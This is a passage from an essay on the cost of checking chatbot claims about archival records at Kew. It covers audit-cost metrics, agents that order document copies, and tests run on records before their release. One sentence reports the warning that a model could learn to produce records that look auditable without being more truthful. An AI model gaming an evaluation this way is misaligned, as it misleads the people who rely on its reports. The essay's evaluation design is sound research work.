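*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) proposes that tests of AI systems report how much work it takes to check answers, as well as how accurate the answers are. It divides this work into three parts: putting the claim in a checkable form, doing the check, and finding out how far to trust the check. For Pell, this would mean working out the full document reference, paying for the search and the copy, and judging whether the searcher could have missed or misread the letter.

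In a made-up example, an AI system reports that a new method scored 58.1 on a test and an older one scored 52.3. Rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes and confirms the 58.1. But the two scores came from different versions of the test data, which a reader could spot in about three seconds if the report listed the versions side by side.

Archival claims would benefit from the same treatment. Two chatbots might be right equally often, but if one gives exact document references and dates and the other writes "the port's outgoing correspondence", the second one's claims could cost about 29 times as much to check at Kew. A test that measured only accuracy would give them the same score.

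Qian and Ge propose a research agenda and haven't tested a system. They warn that a model could learn to produce records that look easy to audit but are no more truthful. A chatbot's estimate of what a check would cost deserves the same suspicion, so the figure should come from the archive's price list and catalogue.

### Agents that order copies

AI agents can now send email and make purchases, so they could order copies of the documents needed to check a claim. Given an exact reference, an agent could fill in the copying form at Kew, pay the fee and read the image when it arrived. Staff would still have to find and photograph the document, and the user would still wait several weeks. There seem to be no published trials of this.

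An agent would save the user an hour or so of unfamiliar forms, which may lead some people to check claims they would otherwise have repeated. But it could also make things worse for archives, because an agent can send a hundred enquiries about invented boxes, where a person who had to write each email might hesitate over a vague reference. Agents should at least run the quick tests first, and order only when they can name a document. An archive could reasonably ask for payment before its staff start looking.

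### Testing models before records are released

Archives regularly put records online that no model has seen. For a short time before each release, someone has the text but chatbots don't, so it's possible to test chatbots on those records without paying for a search to check each answer.

An archive could give testers transcriptions of a random sample of the pages due to go online. Before the pages went online, the testers would write questions from the transcriptions and ask several chatbots, with web search switched on. They would count the true claims, false claims and abstentions, and record whether each reference a chatbot gave would have led a reader to the right document. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

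The questions should not give away the answers. "What happened to Thomas Pell, a clerk at the port?" would be better than "Why did the Collector dismiss Thomas Pell?", which reveals that he was dismissed and by whom. Some questions should ask about clerks the testers made up. A chatbot that was as specific about those clerks as about the real ones would evidently be guessing. The testers should also look for books that quote the letters, because a right answer might come from one of them.

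Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 8% would require checking about 3,200 answers per chatbot. At a minute per answer, this would take about 53 hours, whereas searches at Kew would cost roughly £1 million.

Each batch would work only once, since the released pages could enter the training data of later models. But archives release enough pages each year that new batches wouldn't be hard to find. The testers could also repeat the questions after the release to see whether the chatbots found the new pages or repeated the same made-up answers.

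The sample would still favour the records that archives choose to release, so the testers would also need to run some full searches in other records to see whether a chatbot's error rate was very different there.
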